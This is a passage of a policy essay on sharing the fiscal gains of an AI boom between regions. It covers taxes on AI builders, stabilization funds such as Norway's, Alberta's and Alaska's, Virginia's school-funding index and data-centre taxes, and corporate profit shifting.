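Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, propose taxing the workers who build AI to compensate the workers it displaces. They group workers by job rather than place, but people who build AI live mostly in company hubs. Keeping displaced workers only as well off as before requires a tax rate that rises at first, then falls once the builders' pay has grown enough for a smaller share to cover the compensation. Sharing the gains equally requires a rate that keeps rising as AI improves, so the hubs would give up a growing share of their income.

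Growiec and colleagues consider a country where foreigners own part of the machines and AI, which is the closest they come to discussing regions. Profits leave that country much as they leave a poor region, except that the region can get some of the money back through the national budget.

The US constitution complicates taxing fortunes because it requires the federal government to divide any "direct" tax, except one on income, among the states by population. If the courts treated a tax on unsold shares as a direct tax and not as an income tax, Mississippi would owe as much per person as California, though its residents own far fewer AI shares. The Supreme Court left open in 2024 how such a tax should be treated.

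### Saving the boom revenue

Under the fund, the government collects 45 per head during the boom, spends 30 and saves 15. After five years it has 75 per head, ignoring investment returns. In the crash, revenue falls to 21, and the fund can cover the missing 9 for about eight years. Schools in the poorest region have the same budget in the crash as in the boom.

The hub's view depends on whether its residents regard the savings as theirs. Each year they pay 90 per head in tax and get 30 in spending, so they may see a net contribution of 60, or 45 if they count their share of the savings. If the hub left after five years, it might forfeit savings of 75 per head, about eight times the 9 it would gain each year by leaving, although it would surely demand its share in any negotiation.

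Norway has done this on the largest scale. Its government puts all its net income from oil and gas into a fund and, on average, takes out only the expected return after inflation, which it now estimates at 3% a year. The money it takes out goes into the national budget, with no special share for Stavanger, where the oil industry is based. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the government took out more than it put in for the first time, and it did not have to cut spending to match the lost revenue. By 2025, the fund was worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

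Alberta started a similar fund in 1976 with 30% of its resource revenue. It halved the share in the early 1980s, stopped regular deposits in 1987 and spent most of the investment income. In 2025 the fund held about C$6,000 per Albertan. Successive governments preferred low taxes, and Alberta still has no provincial sales tax. The province also had to pay for schools and hospitals from the same budget, and Ottawa took some of the boom through federal taxes, so Alberta could never have saved as much as Norway.

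Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties since 1976, and residents have received a yearly dividend from the fund since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Since 2018 Alaska has also used the fund to pay for public services. The state has no income tax, so legislators have to choose each year between bigger dividends and better-funded schools. A country that combined a fund with equal payments would face the same choice.

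Alaska and Alberta saved for their own residents. If California did the same, the money would protect California but not Mississippi, and large savings could also make it easier for a region to become independent. A national fund avoids both problems, but only a government with a surplus can save. The United States borrows heavily even during the AI boom, so its nearest equivalent would be to borrow less. California's Legislative Analyst's Office similarly advises the state to forecast revenue somewhat below what recent tax collections suggest, and to use anything above the forecast to build reserves or repay debt. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports a proposed deposit of $47.7 million in Loudoun County's stabilization fund for the 2026 budget year. That is around 4% of what the county now collects from data centres.

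A country that already depends on one hub's taxes also needs its fund to hold assets that do not lose value when the hub's economy declines. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments hold shares in AI companies, which would gain value if AI displaced workers and wage tax revenue shrank. But those shares would lose value in an AI crash. If the fund in the example lost half its value, it could support spending for four years instead of eight.

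### How Virginia shares data-centre wealth

Virginia already moves some data-centre wealth between its counties through school funding. The state and each county or city split the cost of a basic standard of education, and the local share rises with an index of ability to pay. Real property (land and buildings) counts for 50% of the index, residents' income for 40% and taxable retail sales for 10%, according to the Virginia Department of Education's *Composite Index of Local Ability-to-Pay*. Officials scale the index so that local governments cover 45% of the cost across the state, and no locality's index can exceed 0.8.

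Loudoun's index for 2026–28 is 0.5728, so it pays about 57% of its standard cost. Its state aid for the 2027 budget year is $577 million, or about $7,300 per pupil (Virginia Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee, 2026). Lee County, in the state's far south-west, has an index of 0.1821 and gets about $16,800 per pupil. When a new data centre raises the value of Loudoun's property, the county's share rises at the next two-yearly calculation and the state has more to spend elsewhere.

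But the index has barely moved as Loudoun's data centres have multiplied. It was 0.5616 in the department's *2014-2016 Composite Index of Local Ability-to-Pay* (2013) and 0.5383 in its *2018-2020 Composite Index of Local Ability-to-Pay*. JLARC, the legislature's audit commission, found that data centres supplied 31% of Loudoun's local tax revenue in the 2023 budget year, and Loudoun Coalition puts their share at 45% in the 2027 budget.

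One reason is that the index counts data-centre buildings but not the computers inside them. Neighbouring Prince William County collected $144.2 million in 2024 from data centres' land and buildings and $147.1 million from their equipment, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). About half of its data-centre tax therefore came from property that the index leaves out.

A county with average resources has an index of 0.45. If new data centres raise the value of its real property by 20%, the index rises to 0.495. If officials also counted the servers, and these were worth as much as the buildings, the index would be 0.54. For schools with a standard cost of $100 million, leaving out the servers saves the county $4.5 million a year, which the state has to pay instead.

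The sales-tax exemption also keeps exempt data center purchases out of the index, because they are not taxable sales. Companies bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software in the latest year covered by the *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) from VEDP, the state's economic development agency.

Twenty-two counties and cities have a higher index than Loudoun. Some, such as Arlington, are rich, but in Charles City County nearly 64% of students count as poor, as Dwayne Yancey wrote in Cardinal News. Charles City has expensive riverfront land and few pupils, whereas Loudoun's property wealth is spread over 79,000 pupils.

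A 2026 Virginia bill would have made officials count all local revenue from data centres, including the tax on equipment. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) noted that tax-secrecy law generally stops local officials from sharing the figures, so the legislature would have had to change that law too. The bill died in committee in February, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

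Counting revenue would also have rewarded counties that tax equipment lightly. JLARC calculated that $150 million of equipment would bring one county $10.8 million over five years and another $0.4 million, because their tax rates and depreciation rules differ. The bill would have treated the second county as poorer than the first. Applying an average tax rate to the value of the equipment, as Canada's formula does with its provinces' tax bases, would avoid this.

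Virginia's new tax on data centres' electricity shares money less evenly than the school formula does. Most of the revenue will come from Loudoun and Prince William. Great Falls Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* lists transit in Arlington and Alexandria and schools in Fairfax County among the uses, and all three places rank above Loudoun on the state's index of ability to pay. The budget also funds statewide measures.

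### Bargaining power and profits booked abroad

Regions use tax breaks to compete for data centres, so schemes that rely on regional taxes tend to collect less than they could. A national tax removes this competition within the country, since a company would owe the same in Virginia as in Ohio.

Hubs can still bargain over national taxes through their members of parliament, as Western Australia did over the floor on its share of GST revenue. A cap is most exposed to this, because a hub can ask for a lower percentage each time an election is close. An equal payment is harder to bargain down, because every voter would notice a smaller cheque.

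Companies can weaken any national tax on AI by recording their profits in other countries. An AI company can assign its patents or software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the company's other branches for using them. Partly for this reason, Ireland collects billions of euros a year from American technology companies, and since 2024 it has been saving some of the windfall in a national fund. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits, but at a lower rate than their domestic profits. A country that only buys AI services may collect almost no tax on the profits from them.

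Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base companies' contributions to a shared-ownership fund on their domestic sales. California already uses in-state sales to determine how much of a company's profit it taxes. Suppose a company makes $10 billion in profit worldwide and 30% of its sales in a country, but reports only 5% of its profit there. At a 25% tax rate, it pays $125 million. If the country taxed profit in proportion to sales there, the company would owe $750 million.
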